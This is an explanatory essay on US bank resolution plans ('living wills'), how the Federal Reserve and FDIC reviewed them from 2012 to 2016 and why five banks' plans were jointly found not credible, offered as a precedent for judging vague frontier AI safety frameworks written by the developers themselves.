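# Bank living wills found "not credible" as a precedent for rejecting vague AI safety frameworks

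## What is a living will, and what does it mean for regulators to find one "not credible"?

A living will, formally called a resolution plan, is a large bank's plan for winding itself down quickly and in an orderly way under the US Bankruptcy Code. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the largest banks to write one. Two regulators ("the agencies") review the plans together: the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks.

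Bank regulators can reject a safety plan written by the firm itself partly because it says too little, and they have done so. *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) reports that the Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo in April 2016. Some of the weaknesses were vagueness, such as conditions for action that a bank had not properly worked out. Others lay in the bank's finances or structure, and more detail in the plan would not have fixed them.

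### Why Congress required the plans

Lehman Brothers, a Wall Street investment bank, entered bankruptcy in September 2008 without preparing for it. No law required it to prepare, and it had seen no need to. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* says that this lack of preparation contributed to the disruption that followed. It also left the government with two bad options whenever a firm of that size got into trouble: let it go bankrupt unprepared or prop it up.

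Congress responded in two ways, according to *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The first was the Orderly Liquidation Authority, a procedure outside bankruptcy for certain failing financial companies. The second was a requirement to write living wills, which are plans for going through ordinary bankruptcy. The rules forbid these plans from relying on extraordinary support from any government, so a bank cannot assume it will be rescued.

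### How a bank group could fail in order

A large bank is a group of companies. The parent, called the holding company, issues shares and borrows from investors. It owns the subsidiaries: a bank that takes deposits, broker-dealers that trade securities, companies abroad, and often others that run shared services such as computer systems. Customers deal mostly with the subsidiaries. A subsidiary or branch that is important to the group's critical operations or main businesses is a "material entity". Critical operations are those that would threaten the financial stability of the United States if they stopped.

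Under the usual strategy, only the parent goes bankrupt. Before it files, it passes capital (funds that can absorb losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that can quickly be turned into cash) down to the material entities. These entities keep making payments, lending and trading while the parent's shareholders and creditors take the losses in bankruptcy court. The Federal Reserve and FDIC noted in 2016 that many of the largest groups held substantial long-term debt at the parent that could absorb losses. Bank of New York Mellon's 2015 plan instead relied on a bridge bank, a temporary institution that carries on a failed bank's business.

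The strategy depends heavily on timing. Suppose a trading subsidiary would need $20 billion to meet its obligations through the parent's bankruptcy, and the parent has $30 billion on hand. The parent can save the subsidiary if it acts at once, but not if its directors hesitate until losses have left it with only $12 billion. A workable plan therefore needs triggers, which are stated conditions, such as liquidity falling below a set level, that oblige named people to take a named action. It also needs a playbook, which sets out who must do what, and when, as the bank approaches failure. In their 2016 review, the agencies checked whether each bank had tied its decision to file for bankruptcy to an estimate of the money its subsidiaries would need.

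Other firms can also disrupt the strategy. Many derivatives contracts let the other party terminate early when a bank becomes insolvent, and a rush of terminations could cause otherwise sound subsidiaries to fail. By April 2016, all eight of the largest US banks had signed an industry protocol that temporarily suspends some of those rights.

### What a plan contains, who files and who can read it

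The statute itself requires fairly little. Section 165(d), in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, lists three kinds of information: how the group protects its insured bank from risks in its other subsidiaries; a full description of its ownership, assets, liabilities and contracts; and its guarantees, major counterparties and pledged collateral. The agencies can jointly require any other information.

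*Resolution Plans Required* (2011), the Federal Reserve and FDIC rule that put section 165(d) into effect, mainly requires a "strategic analysis" of how the company could go through bankruptcy in practice. The company must state its key assumptions and the evidence for them, describe the specific actions it would take, and estimate how long each material step would need. It must list the plan's weaknesses, with a timeline for fixing them. It must also show the funding needs and resources of its material entities, describe the information systems managers would depend on in a crisis, and name a senior official responsible for the plan. The board of directors must approve the plan before filing, but the directors do not have to attest to its contents.

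Commenters on the draft rule disagreed about how detailed the plans should be. Some wanted a "principle-based" approach, in which each bank would settle the contents with its supervisors. Another wanted very specific, operational plans, backed by practice exercises. The final rule set a minimum list of contents and left much to later discussion with each bank. It also included a separate completeness check, in which the agencies had 60 days to look for missing information in a new plan and the bank had 30 days to supply it. The current rule no longer includes this check.

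Fewer companies have to file living wills now than under the original rule. The 2011 rule covered bank holding companies and foreign banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and the agencies expected 124 companies to file, 20 of them with full plans. They estimated that a first full plan would take 9,200 hours on average. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Under the current regulations (eCFR, *Resolution Plans*), the largest US banks file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter targeted one. Other filers report every three years, and many owe only a reduced plan that describes what has changed. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026), one group of 2025 filings included the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign banks. The statute also covers nonbank financial companies supervised by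 the Federal Reserve, but there are currently none, according to a speech from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026).

Outsiders see only a small part of each plan. The public section names the material entities and main businesses, gives summary financial information, and describes the strategy "at a high level". The rest is mostly confidential. In 2011 the agencies argued that publishing it would reduce the quality and extent of what banks told them, and could hamper an orderly wind-down in a crisis. That argument is reasonable, but it means nobody outside the process can tell from a thin public summary whether the full plan is thin as well. The feedback letters, in which the agencies give each bank their written findings, are better evidence. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve published its letters to the eight largest US banks.

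### The test for rejection and what follows from it

The agencies can reject a plan if they jointly determine that it "is not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy. "Not credible" is the usual shorthand for the whole test. The judgment concerns what would happen if the bank failed, not whether it is close to failing.

The 2011 rule defines a "rapid and orderly resolution" but not "credible", the other half of the test. It describes such a resolution as a reorganization or liquidation that a company can complete within a reasonable time and in a way that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. Some commenters had asked for a definition of "credible" or for the standard the agencies would apply, while others preferred to let the standard develop through supervision. The agencies largely chose to let it develop, expecting their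 review process to evolve, and said they did not expect to find the first plans deficient.

By 2016 the agencies could describe their criteria in more detail. A plan needed reasonable assumptions supported by detailed information. It had to address the main obstacles to an orderly resolution, and the bank had to be able to carry out its strategy in a range of failure scenarios and market conditions. A vague plan is likely to fall short on all of these. But the agencies judge the bank as well as the document, so a very precise plan could also fall short if the bank had too little cash in the right subsidiary or a structure too tangled to separate. Section 165(d) allows for this by requiring a revised plan to include any changes to the bank's operations and corporate structure that the bank proposes in order to make the plan work.

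The law sets out the following sequence.

1. Both agencies review the plan. They can demand further information and access to the bank's staff. Under the current rule they normally have twelve months to send written feedback.
2. If both conclude that the plan fails the statutory test, they make a joint determination. One agency's view is not enough.
3. They must then notify the bank of the deficiencies in its plan.
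4. The bank submits a revised plan, within 90 days unless the agencies set another period. It must explain what it has changed and why the plan is now credible. In 2016 the five banks had from April 13 until October 1.
5. If the bank misses the deadline, or if both agencies find the revision inadequate, they may jointly impose tighter rules on its capital, leverage (its borrowing relative to its capital) or liquidity. They may also limit its growth, activities or operations. These measures last until both agencies agree that the bank has fixed the deficiencies.
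6. If the bank still has not fixed them two years after those measures began, the agencies may order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators.

On paper these powers are severe, since few regulators can break up a company over an inadequate plan, but they are also slow and discretionary. After making a joint determination, the agencies must notify the bank, but the law never requires them to impose a penalty, and either agency can stop the process by declining to agree. They could not force a sale until more than two years after the first rejection.

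The agencies never write a replacement plan. In their 2016 account, they wrote that the job of working out how a bank could fail safely "remains with the firm itself", however detailed their feedback. The finished plan does not bind a bankruptcy court or a government receiver, and private parties cannot sue on the basis of it. Its practical use is in supervision before a failure, when the agencies can examine the bank's preparations and press it to improve them.

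### Deficiencies and shortcomings

The agencies classify the more serious weaknesses as deficiencies or shortcomings. A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies agree could undermine the feasibility of the plan, alone or together with other weaknesses. A shortcoming raises questions about feasibility, but the agencies have not jointly called it a deficiency. The 2011 rule defined neither term. The agencies explained both in their 2016 account, and the regulations now contain very similar definitions.

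Only a deficiency can lead to the penalties. A bank with a deficiency must fix it by a set date or face possible restrictions. A bank with a shortcoming generally has until its next plan to fix it, and if it doesn't, the agencies may then call the shortcoming a deficiency. They can also find a deficiency in something they have never criticized before.

Whether a flaw counts as a deficiency or a shortcoming can depend on whether the regulators agree. In April 2016 the FDIC alone found that Goldman Sachs's plan failed the statutory test, and the Federal Reserve alone found the same of Morgan Stanley's. Because neither finding was joint, both banks had only shortcomings to address, by July 2017. The five banks with joint findings had to act nine months sooner.

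A more recent case shows how much doubt the agencies can express without starting the sequence. On September 29, 2026, they released letters to 15 banking organizations about their October 2025 plans (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). They doubted the feasibility of American Express's plan but issued no formal deficiency to any of the 15 (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026). American Express therefore has criticism to answer but faces no statutory penalty unless the agencies go further.

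### The same arrangement in AI

An AI safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do when those risks reach set levels. The dangers have little in common with those of a bank failure, but in both cases the regulated firm writes the document that others judge it against. That gives the firm a reason to avoid specific commitments. A bank can't miss a trigger for action if its living will doesn't name one. A developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards would likewise find it very hard to break that promise, even under an AI law that requires it to follow its own framework.

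## Why did the feedback of 2012 to 2015 not produce usable plans?

The five banks whose living wills the agencies found not credible in April 2016 already had experience writing them. By then, most of the largest banks had filed four rounds of plans and received common guidance, individual letters and comments on their drafts. Banks complained that the agencies had never made clear what a plan needed to pass. One senior regulator replied that firms that write restructuring plans for clients should be able to write their own. Both arguments were valid, but they applied to different weaknesses in the plans.

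### The first plans and the five obstacles

Eleven banking groups filed the first plans in July 2012. Seven were American, and the others were Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS. They had little to fear, because the 2011 rule had reassured them and, according to American Banker's *Regulators Mandate New Rules for Living Will Updates*, regulators had signaled that they would not punish banks over the first drafts.

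The agencies took more than nine months to respond. In April 2013 they issued common guidance instead of comments on each plan, and they moved the next deadline from July to October. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Guidance for 2013 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions by Domestic Covered Companies* centered on five obstacles that the agencies had found while reading the 2012 plans:

1. Multiple competing insolvencies. Courts and authorities in several countries could each take charge of a different part of the group, under different laws, and critical operations could stop as a result.
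2. Global cooperation. Foreign regulators could "ring-fence" assets, which means keeping them in their own country to protect local creditors.
3. Operations and interconnectedness. A subsidiary could lose computer systems, staff or other services that it gets from a sister company or an outside supplier. It could also lose access to the systems that process payments and settle trades.
4. Counterparty actions. The bank's trading partners could close out derivatives and short-term loans in such volume that they overwhelmed the bank or disrupted markets.
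5. Funding and liquidity. One subsidiary, or the operations in one country, could run out of cash even if the group still had some elsewhere.

Each bank had to discuss every obstacle separately and give a timeline for reducing it. It had to explain how it would meet its obligations if it lost access to any of its 20 main providers of payment, clearing and settlement services. For each country with a material entity, it had to list what the authorities there would need to do, or refrain from doing, and what would happen if they did otherwise. It could plan on no more than 30 days of preparation before bankruptcy, and it had to justify any assumption that was not on the agencies' list.

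The agencies mostly asked for descriptions, such as a "high level discussion" of what the bank was doing about the obstacles and a "general description" of its steps through bankruptcy. They did not say how simple a group's structure had to become or how much cash a subsidiary should hold, so a bank could answer most of the questions at length while changing very little about itself.

### What the 2014 letters objected to

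The eleven groups filed their second plans in October 2013, and the Federal Reserve and FDIC sent each group a letter on August 5, 2014. In *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014), the agencies acknowledged better narratives and attempts to address the five obstacles, but described two weaknesses that many of the plans shared.

The first problem was that the plans relied on assumptions the agencies considered "unrealistic or inadequately supported" about how customers, counterparties, investors, clearing houses and regulators would behave as the bank failed. For instance, a plan might count on foreign regulators letting cash leave their countries during a crisis. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, thought that would be foolish, and in *Credibility of the 2013 Living Wills Submitted By First Wave Filers* (2014) he expected ring-fencing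 to be the norm.

The second was "the failure to make, or even to identify" the changes in structure and practice that an orderly bankruptcy would need. The agencies told the banks to simplify their legal structures, amend contracts that let counterparties terminate early, and make sure shared services would keep running. They also wanted a holding company structure suited to resolution and proof that each bank could produce reliable information quickly.

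Only some of the faults the agencies found were vagueness. If a bank assumes without evidence that foreign regulators will cooperate, a fuller document could supply the evidence, but if no regulator would give that cooperation, the plan may be clear and still wrong. A bank can also fill a gap in its plan by identifying a necessary change, but more writing cannot substitute for making the change. The agencies' public summary does not show how common each fault was, and they did not release the letters to individual banks, as Boyle and Scrafford noted at the time in *Raising the bar on living wills*.

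Hoenig complained that the firms had submitted thousands of pages without showing a clear path through bankruptcy. None had shown where it would borrow once it was in bankruptcy. He also objected that the largest banks had assets of nearly 22 times their capital on average, compared with about 12 times for the rest of the industry, which left them less time to react to losses.

### Why the FDIC acted alone

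The two agencies agreed on the letters but not on whether the plans were credible. The FDIC's board found that all eleven plans were not credible and would not facilitate an orderly resolution. The Federal Reserve's board said only that the banks must act to improve. Without a joint determination, the FDIC's finding could not lead to a penalty or even require a bank to submit a revised plan. Norton (2014), an FDIC director, acknowledged this on the day of the vote in *Statement of Jeremiah O. Norton*.

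In a separate statement of its reasons, the Federal Reserve (2014) noted that the agencies had promised to treat the early plans as a foundation for better ones, and that they had not yet given the banks joint guidance on the weaknesses of the 2013 plans. It considered the new letters an effective way to notify each bank of the concrete steps it had to take and to make the bank take them.

At the FDIC, Hoenig based his case on the plans' contents. He judged that they worked only with unrealistic assumptions and with direct or indirect public support, which Congress had meant to end. FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg put more weight on the letters. In *Issuance of Joint Letters to the First-Wave Resolution Plan Filers* (Gruenberg, 2014), he called them the most important step so far because they directed banks to make "specific substantive changes".

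The Federal Reserve and the FDIC seem to have disagreed more about fairness and timing than about the quality of the plans. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) suggested that they may have differed over whether it was proper to fail a bank before giving it individual feedback and a chance to respond. FDIC officials later told auditors that the two staffs had generally agreed on the facts. According to American Banker's *Regulators Rebuke Living Wills of Three More Banks*, the FDIC was inclined to start the statutory clock in 2014, but the Federal Reserve chose not to. The boards split the same way over three other banks' 2014 plans.

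Both agencies warned that they expected to use their legal powers if the plans due in July 2015 did not respond to the letters. Even so, they asked for "significant progress" by that date rather than finished work. Cleary Gottlieb noted that the Federal Reserve avoided saying it would call an unimproved plan "not credible".

### Slow feedback and an undisclosed test

The August 2014 letters arrived about five weeks too late for that year's plans, which the banks had filed by July 1. The agencies gave those plans only an abbreviated review and no written feedback. A bank therefore had no individual criticism to work from until it wrote its fourth plan, due three years after its first.

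Contact then became more frequent. The agencies met each of the eleven banks in September 2014 to discuss the letters, and in December they offered to review parts of the 2015 plans in advance. In February 2015 they sent written comments on these previews, identifying assumptions that were forbidden or unsupported. They also clarified some requirements in the August letters. This feedback was much closer to being useful, but it came five months before the deadline, and staff warned that their views did not bind the two boards that would vote on the plans.

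The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the whole process in *Resolution Plans*, published on April 12, 2016. Its auditors studied the agencies' procedures, guidance and feedback, and their records of the 2012 to 2014 reviews. The auditors also interviewed 25 companies and 20 outside specialists, such as bankruptcy lawyers, investors and academics.

GAO found that the agencies had not disclosed how they decided whether a plan was credible. The FDIC had recently developed a framework with three broad questions about whether the plan would work, whether the company could carry it out, and whether planning for failure was part of how the company was governed. The Federal Reserve was still finishing its own version. The FDIC treated its framework as confidential. The feedback was confidential too, so banks could not compare what they had been told. The agencies also did not promise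 that a bank would pass if it fixed every listed weakness.

Nearly all of the eight larger companies that GAO asked about the standard called it subjective and poorly defined. One feared wasting time and money on an unclear goal. Another did not know what the agencies meant by a "rational and less complex legal structure", which is understandable, since the agencies had told each bank to write its own criteria for one. These companies had an interest in blaming their regulators, but GAO's auditors also read notes of the September 2014 meetings and found that banks were still asking what the letters required.

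The other main criticism was delay. The agencies took almost nine months on average to send feedback, and in one case thirteen. With plans due every year, a bank had about three months left to study the comments, rewrite the plan and get its directors' approval, and the approval alone could take that long. Review teams usually finished their analysis in about four months. The agencies spent much of the remaining time deciding which problems mattered most, agreeing on a response and drafting the letters.

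The agencies accepted GAO's recommendations to publish their frameworks and reconsider annual filing. On April 13, the day after GAO's report came out, they published an account of how they had assessed the 2015 plans and announced that five banks' plans had failed. They introduced the current, longer filing cycles in 2019, as GAO later reported.

### Unwilling banks or unclear regulators?

The banks may have written weak plans because they had no reason to write better ones. The advocacy group Better Markets went further in *Wall Street's Biggest Banks Purposefully Flunk 'Living Will' Test* (2014), accusing the banks of failing deliberately and arguing that an end to taxpayer bailouts was the last thing Wall Street wanted. The motive is plausible, since lenders charge a bank less if they expect the government to rescue it. But a bad plan is poor evidence of intent, because a bank that was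 merely confused could submit much the same document.

Better evidence supports a milder version, in which banks did what the rules demanded and little more. Banks faced almost no risk of a penalty for their early plans. The consultancy PwC (2015) observed that the public summaries of earlier plans gave essentially the minimum information required, and that banks disclosed more in 2015 after regulators asked them to. Public summaries are only a small part of the plans and may not be typical, but they suggest that banks would disclose more when told exactly what to add.

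Some evidence supports the banks' explanation that regulators had not said what they wanted. Cleary Gottlieb argued that the lack of meaningful feedback through three filings had seriously impaired a process designed as a dialogue. Most of the ten larger companies in GAO's sample said the guidance was not specific enough and seemed to address the industry as a whole. The Federal Reserve had effectively conceded part of the point when it explained its vote in 2014. Officials at both agencies told GAO that their early reviews had concentrated on basic obstacles. Federal Reserve officials said they could be more specific only as they learned more about each company, so the regulators were partly using the first plans to find out what to ask for.

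Hoenig rejected the complaint, writing that bankruptcy law itself provided guidance and that many of these firms employed experts who prepared restructuring plans for companies around the world. In 2016 the agencies took a similar but milder position, that the planning remained each bank's own job.

The April 2013 guidance helps to settle which explanation fits which weakness. In it, the agencies explicitly told banks to support their assumptions and asked them, country by country, what would happen if foreign authorities did not cooperate. A bank that still submitted unsupported assumptions six months later could not fairly say that nobody had warned it. The banks have a better case on structure, because the agencies did not directly tell them to simplify their structures until August 2014, and even then did not define "simple". Still, the banks had little excuse for failing to identify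 a needed change, since the 2011 rule and the 2013 guidance required them to identify weaknesses and propose remedies.

Neither explanation is complete. No bank could make a foreign regulator cooperate, and rewriting derivatives contracts required an industry-wide agreement. *What a way to make a living (will)*, an editorial in the trade publication GlobalCapital, agreed that the banks had failed but called the task nearly impossible, because it asked managers to plan for the failure of all their other plans. That overstates the difficulty, because a bank can find out which subsidiaries share a computer system and how much cash each would need, even though it cannot predict what will ruin it.

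The agencies had good reason to leave the planning to the banks, which knew their own businesses best, but this did not justify withholding the criteria for passing. When the largest banks filed again in July 2015, they had received individual letters and a warning that both agencies might act this time, but they still had not seen the framework the agencies would use to judge them.

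## What did the regulators find wrong in April 2016?

On April 13, 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced their verdicts on the 2015 plans of eight US banks considered "systemically important" because their failure could threaten the wider financial system. Each agency's board voted unanimously. The agencies jointly found five plans not credible, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted they had never done before. Vague triggers and rules were the main problem in only about a third of the deficiencies. The rest mostly concerned unfinished work, weak estimates, doubtful assumptions and, at Wells Fargo, plain mistakes.

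| Bank | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Joint determination | Estimates of cash needs; triggers |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Joint determination | Shared services not fully identified; bridge bank strategy; slow application of its own rules for simplifying its structure |
| JPMorgan Chase | Joint determination | Estimates and location of cash; rules for simplifying its structure, and options for selling businesses; plan for shrinking its trading; triggers |
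| State Street | Joint determination | Shared services not fully identified; rules for simplifying its structure; capital assumptions; estimates of cash needs |
| Wells Fargo | Joint determination | Errors in the plan; shared services not fully identified, and an unproven plan to sell the bank in regional units; rules for simplifying its structure |
| Goldman Sachs | Failed by the FDIC alone | Estimates of cash needs; plan for winding down derivatives; triggers |
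| Morgan Stanley | Failed by the Federal Reserve alone | Liquidity available for resolution |
| Citigroup | Shortcomings only | Mainly triggers |

The table covers every deficiency at the first five banks. The weaknesses at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley counted only as shortcomings. The agencies reissued Morgan Stanley's letter because a drafting error had labeled one of the bank's shortcomings a deficiency, but the correction did not change what the bank had to do.

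The number of deficiencies is a poor guide to how bad a plan was. The Federal Reserve and FDIC explained that the work a bank had to do depended on the nature of its deficiencies, not their number. Wells Fargo had three deficiencies and no shortcomings, while Bank of America's *2016 Resolution Plan Submission* (2016) covers two deficiencies and three shortcomings.

### How the agencies reviewed the plans

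Each agency set up teams to review individual banks and other teams to compare all the banks on a single issue, such as liquidity. Oversight teams checked that the reviews were consistent. The two agencies then reconciled their findings and wrote joint letters. They concentrated on the strategy that each bank preferred, and their published framework names seven main areas:

1. Capital. Could the bank get enough capital to its material entities to keep them running, without its creditors disrupting the transfer?
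2. Liquidity. Could it estimate how much cash each material entity would need, and did it hold enough in places where it could use it quickly?
3. Governance mechanisms. Would its triggers reveal trouble early enough for directors to prepare and to file for bankruptcy on time?
4. Operational capabilities. Could it keep payments and shared services going, keep track of its collateral and produce reliable data on each legal entity?
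5. Legal entity rationalization, which means simplifying the group's legal structure. Had the bank adopted rules for a structure that would be easier to wind down, and had it prepared parts of the business for sale?
6. Derivatives and trading activities. Had it fully analyzed how it would wind down or shrink its trading?
7. Responsiveness. Had it acted on the agencies' earlier feedback?

### What kinds of fault were the deficiencies?

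The five rejected plans had 16 deficiencies in total. The Federal Reserve and FDIC classified these by area, so their headings do not show whether a plan was vague or the bank had a deeper problem. The table below sorts the deficiencies by their main fault, using the summaries the agencies published with the letters. The sorting is rough because many deficiencies combined several faults.

| Main fault | Number | Where it occurred |
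|---|---|---|
| Vague triggers or rules | 5 | Triggers at Bank of America and JPMorgan; rules for simplifying the structure at JPMorgan, State Street and Wells Fargo |
| Inadequate estimates of cash needs | 3 | Bank of America, JPMorgan, State Street |
| Unfinished work | 4 | Shared services at Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Wells Fargo; Bank of New York Mellon's application of its own rules |
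| Doubtful assumptions or no fallback | 3 | Bank of New York Mellon's bridge bank; State Street's capital; JPMorgan's trading |
| Errors | 1 | Wells Fargo |

The inadequate estimates are the hardest shortcoming to classify, because a bank may have calculated a number but left it out of its plan, or may never have calculated it.

### Where the plans were vague

JPMorgan's strategy required the parent to fund its subsidiaries through its own bankruptcy, so it had to know the most cash that each subsidiary might need on any one day. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) objected that JPMorgan had not given enough daily forecasts to show this. It had provided daily cash flows for the first seven and last four days of the "runway", the period of distress that ends when the parent files for bankruptcy, and for only three days after the filing. A subsidiary's worst day could easily fall outside those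 14 days. JPMorgan had also left out some of the flows between its own companies, such as collateral for derivatives trades with each other.

Goldman Sachs's plan had similar gaps. According to the letter the firm received from the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016), it assumed that certain subsidiaries would each need a minimum amount of liquid assets but barely explained how it arrived at that amount. It had not worked out a minimum for the other subsidiaries meant to stay out of bankruptcy. It also did not explain whether it would keep, sell or wind down a large volume of derivatives.

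The agencies concluded that JPMorgan had no appropriate model for estimating these needs. If so, the bank would have to build one, not just add a few pages on the missing days. American Banker's guide to the eight letters quoted the bank's chief financial officer, Marianne Lake, as expecting "significant work", which suggests that she foresaw more than a rewrite.

The weaknesses in the triggers were much closer to pure vagueness. JPMorgan's playbooks for its directors listed many actions for the runway period but did not link them to any specific trigger. They also lacked detail on how the directors would learn of the bank's condition. No trigger tied the decision to file for bankruptcy to the bank's estimate of what its subsidiaries would need. The directors could therefore have followed the playbooks and still filed too late.

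Goldman Sachs had the opposite problem. Its triggers for passing information upward and for considering action did not lead to specific actions. Its playbook for directors offered only "general and subjective considerations" for when to begin those actions.

The agencies treated some vague triggers as more serious than others. They considered triggers critical at JPMorgan because the parent had to send large amounts of money to its subsidiaries at the right moment. Goldman Sachs already held more of its liquidity in its subsidiaries, which the agencies acknowledged made it less dependent on triggers. This may help explain why the agencies jointly found a deficiency in JPMorgan's triggers, while only the FDIC found one in Goldman's. Citigroup's triggers also had weaknesses, but neither agency called them a deficiency.

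The rules for simplifying each bank's legal structure were vague in a different way. The agencies had told banks in 2014 to write these rules themselves, and JPMorgan responded with a long list of "Target-State Principles". Many of them did not require any action that would make the bank easier to wind down. Some gave managers a great deal of discretion to allow a more complex structure without considering the effect on resolution. Managers could therefore put everyday business needs ahead of ease of resolution without breaking any rule.

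Wells Fargo's rules had much the same weakness. Some could have led to useful changes, but the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) told the bank that others "lack the specificity required for consistent implementation". Two managers could apply the same rule to the same subsidiary and reach different decisions. Wells Fargo also had a separate set of commercially minded "Guiding Principles" and no adequate way to decide which set should prevail. The agencies worried about this partly because the bank was still expanding, and its rules had to cover future subsidiaries as well as existing ones.

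JPMorgan's options for selling parts of itself were vague in two ways. The agencies found its discussion of possible buyers and deal structures so generic that it could apply to any business line. A buyer for an asset management business may have no interest in a payments business, so a discussion that fits both is unlikely to help sell either. JPMorgan also put off most of the difficult questions. For one business it might sell, it had properly analyzed only one obstacle, its contracts with important suppliers. It left others, including regulatory approvals and communication with clients, to address "at the time of the transaction", which would probably be in the middle of a crisis, when the bank would have the least time to deal with them.

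### Faults that better writing could not fix

Parts of Wells Fargo's plan were precise but wrong. The errors were material, and the bank had to resubmit its financial information. Some affected the analysis for the least-cost test, which the FDIC uses to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. Others concerned the amount of liquid assets the bank would have left when the FDIC took it over. The starting amount and the rate at which it fell were inconsistent with the plan's premise that the bank had failed.

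Wells Fargo had told the agencies that a steering committee of its leaders, its resolution planning office and its business lines had all contributed to the plan, yet it still contained these errors. The agencies therefore treated the errors as evidence of poor quality control and weak oversight by senior management, and classed the deficiency under governance.

State Street's capital deficiency came from its assumptions about how much capital it would need to carry out its strategy. The agencies wanted a projection that stayed at or above the level at which regulators consider a bank well capitalized. To meet that demand, State Street needed different numbers, and perhaps more capital to support them, rather than a fuller explanation of its old assumptions.

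JPMorgan's most serious problem may have been where it held its cash. The parent planned to withdraw money from its foreign operations shortly before bankruptcy and use it to support its subsidiaries. Some of that money was on deposit at a branch that could face heavy withdrawals in a crisis. The authorities there might then stop the cash from leaving, and the parent would not have enough to support the subsidiaries. A clearer plan would have made this risk easier to see but would not have reduced it.

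The agencies were concerned partly about whether JPMorgan's parent company could get at the group's money in time. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told investors that it had "tons of liquidity", American Banker reported. That may have been true of the group as a whole, but it did not address the agencies' concern.

JPMorgan's main US bank owned its British trading company through several layers of intermediate companies, which could complicate or delay sending the trading company new capital. The parent company could have provided the money directly and more quickly, but that might have triggered legal limits on dealings between a bank and its affiliates or disrupted the trading company's existing funding.

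JPMorgan's plan for its trading business relied too heavily on expected support from the parent company. With that support, the bank expected to shrink its trading in an orderly way. It had not analyzed what it would do if rating agencies downgraded the trading companies and other firms stopped dealing with them, which left it without a proper fallback.

The agencies doubted Bank of New York Mellon's strategy itself. American Banker reported that they were not convinced that two of its companies, BNY Mellon Trust and the Bank of New York Mellon, would fail at the same time, as the plan assumed. The agencies let the bank either resolve their concerns about its bridge bank or choose another approach. BNY Mellon then switched to the more common strategy, in which only the parent goes bankrupt. The switch suggests that the problem was more than a poor description of a sound strategy.

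Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Wells Fargo had also not finished identifying the shared services that supported their critical operations. To fill this gap, a bank must find out which staff, computer systems and contracts each operation depends on, although the gap can look like vagueness in the plan. Wells Fargo planned to separate its main bank into regional units and sell them, an option the agencies welcomed. But it had not shown which services and key staff each unit would need to keep running after a sale.

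### Lack of progress as a deficiency

In the 2016 review, a lack of "demonstrable progress" on a problem raised in 2014 could also be enough for the agencies to find a deficiency in a bank's plan. They compared the work each bank had completed with the bank's own schedule. For the remaining work, they expected a timetable with interim goals that they could check.

Regulators based four of the 16 deficiencies at least partly on slow progress. Three concerned the unfinished lists of shared services. The fourth was that Bank of New York Mellon had written rules for simplifying its structure but had not applied them to all its material entities. Wells Fargo had almost the opposite problem, because its rules were too vague to apply consistently.

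Wells Fargo shows how an unresolved criticism could become more serious. In November 2014 neither agency found a deficiency in its plan, but they gave it a list of shortcomings to address. It did not do enough about them, and in 2016 the agencies jointly rejected its next plan, even though the bank had made improvements such as closing many subsidiaries and increasing its liquid assets.

This policy made it harder for a bank to answer the same criticism every year with another promise. But it was somewhat harsh where the agencies had not explained clearly what they wanted, as with the "rational" legal structures that puzzled some banks. The banks had a weaker excuse on shared services. The agencies had told Wells Fargo in a 2014 letter, and again in February 2015, that they expected agreements to keep those services running, and the bank could hardly complete them without knowing what the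 services were.

### Did the regulators demand false precision?

Nobody can know in advance what will ruin a bank or how its customers will react, so a forecast of its cash flows on the twelfth day of a crisis may be little more than a guess. A skeptic could argue that the agencies were demanding figures that looked exact but revealed little about what would happen. Worse, the figures could lead directors and regulators to think they understood a crisis that would turn out quite differently. The agencies themselves acknowledged that the preparations "cannot guarantee" a simple or smooth resolution.

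The agencies wanted the detail mainly because JPMorgan's board would need it to decide when to put the parent into bankruptcy. They wanted the board to compare the cash that the subsidiaries would need with the cash still available. An estimate can help with this even if it is somewhat inaccurate, especially if the bank adds a cautious margin, as the agencies asked JPMorgan to do. Without an estimate, the directors would have little way of knowing when they were about to run out of time.

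Some of the agencies' demands should also make a plan less dependent on any one forecast. JPMorgan needed sale options that would suit different market conditions, and a way to wind down its derivatives if its trading companies lost their credit ratings.

Specific numbers are also easier to check than vague assurances. Regulators could find Wells Fargo's mistakes because it had given figures for its liquid assets, and those figures were inconsistent with the bank having failed. If it had promised only "adequate" liquid assets, regulators would have had no figure to test. The mistakes also show that a number shouldn't be trusted just because it is exact.

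The skeptic's case is strongest on derivatives. The agencies attached tables to their letters in which a bank had to estimate the losses and cash effects of winding down its derivatives over 12 to 18 months, broken down by subsidiary and by trading unit or product. Markets could behave very strangely after a major dealer failed, so many of these estimates might be badly wrong. It would be a mistake to read the tables as a forecast, but they could still show which positions would be hardest to get rid of.

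The objection is much weaker against the complaints about triggers and rules, because those complaints concern the bank's own conduct. JPMorgan could not predict when its liquidity would fall to a dangerous level, but it could decide what its directors would do if that happened. Wells Fargo did not need to foresee a crisis to write a rule that its managers would apply consistently.

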